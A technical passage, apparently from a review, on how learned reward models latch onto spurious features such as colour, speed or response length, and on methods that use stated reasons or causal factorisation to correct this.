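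A bisimulation encoder would keep the arm's speed under either the true or the learned reward, because speed determines where the arm will be next. The learned reward would mainly move states with different speeds further apart in the representation. In an itch-scratching task, the reward model predicted held-out preferences with 92.8% accuracy, but the robot trained on it succeeded only 1.3% of the time, compared with 97% when trained on the true reward. The model's inputs contained all the information it needed, but performance improved greatly only when Tien and colleagues added an explicit feature for successful scratching.

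The same failure persists in recent work. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of trajectories in which a robot handled either the larger or the smaller of two cubes. The larger cube was always preferred, and within each task it always had the same colour. When they swapped the colours at test time, the accuracy of a model trained on images of the picking task alone fell from 83.3% to 16.7%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would if the model judged by colour and ignored size, because swapping the colours would then reverse every prediction.

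Hwang and colleagues added a short reason to each preference, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a direction in the space of trajectory representations. Training splits each representation into a part along this direction and a remainder. The part along the direction has to explain the preference, while the remainder has to contribute equally to the reward of both trajectories. The table shows accuracy on images after the colour swap:

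| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task separately | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks together | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks together, with reasons | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Training on all four tasks helped even without reasons. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour no longer predicted the preference across tasks. Invariant causal prediction uses this kind of variation between environments. Reasons add information that the preferences lack, so they can indicate whether size or colour determines the preference even when the two always coincide within a task. In experiments with measurements instead of images, models without reasons improved only slightly as the number of comparisons per task rose from 200 to 2,000.

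Reward models for language models have similar problems. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes how they can learn to reward the length or style of a response, and proposes separating such features from those that determine the true reward. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) first isolates the variables that reflect human preferences, then trains the reward model on those alone. Bisimulation works in the opposite order because it needs a reward to determine which variables to keep.
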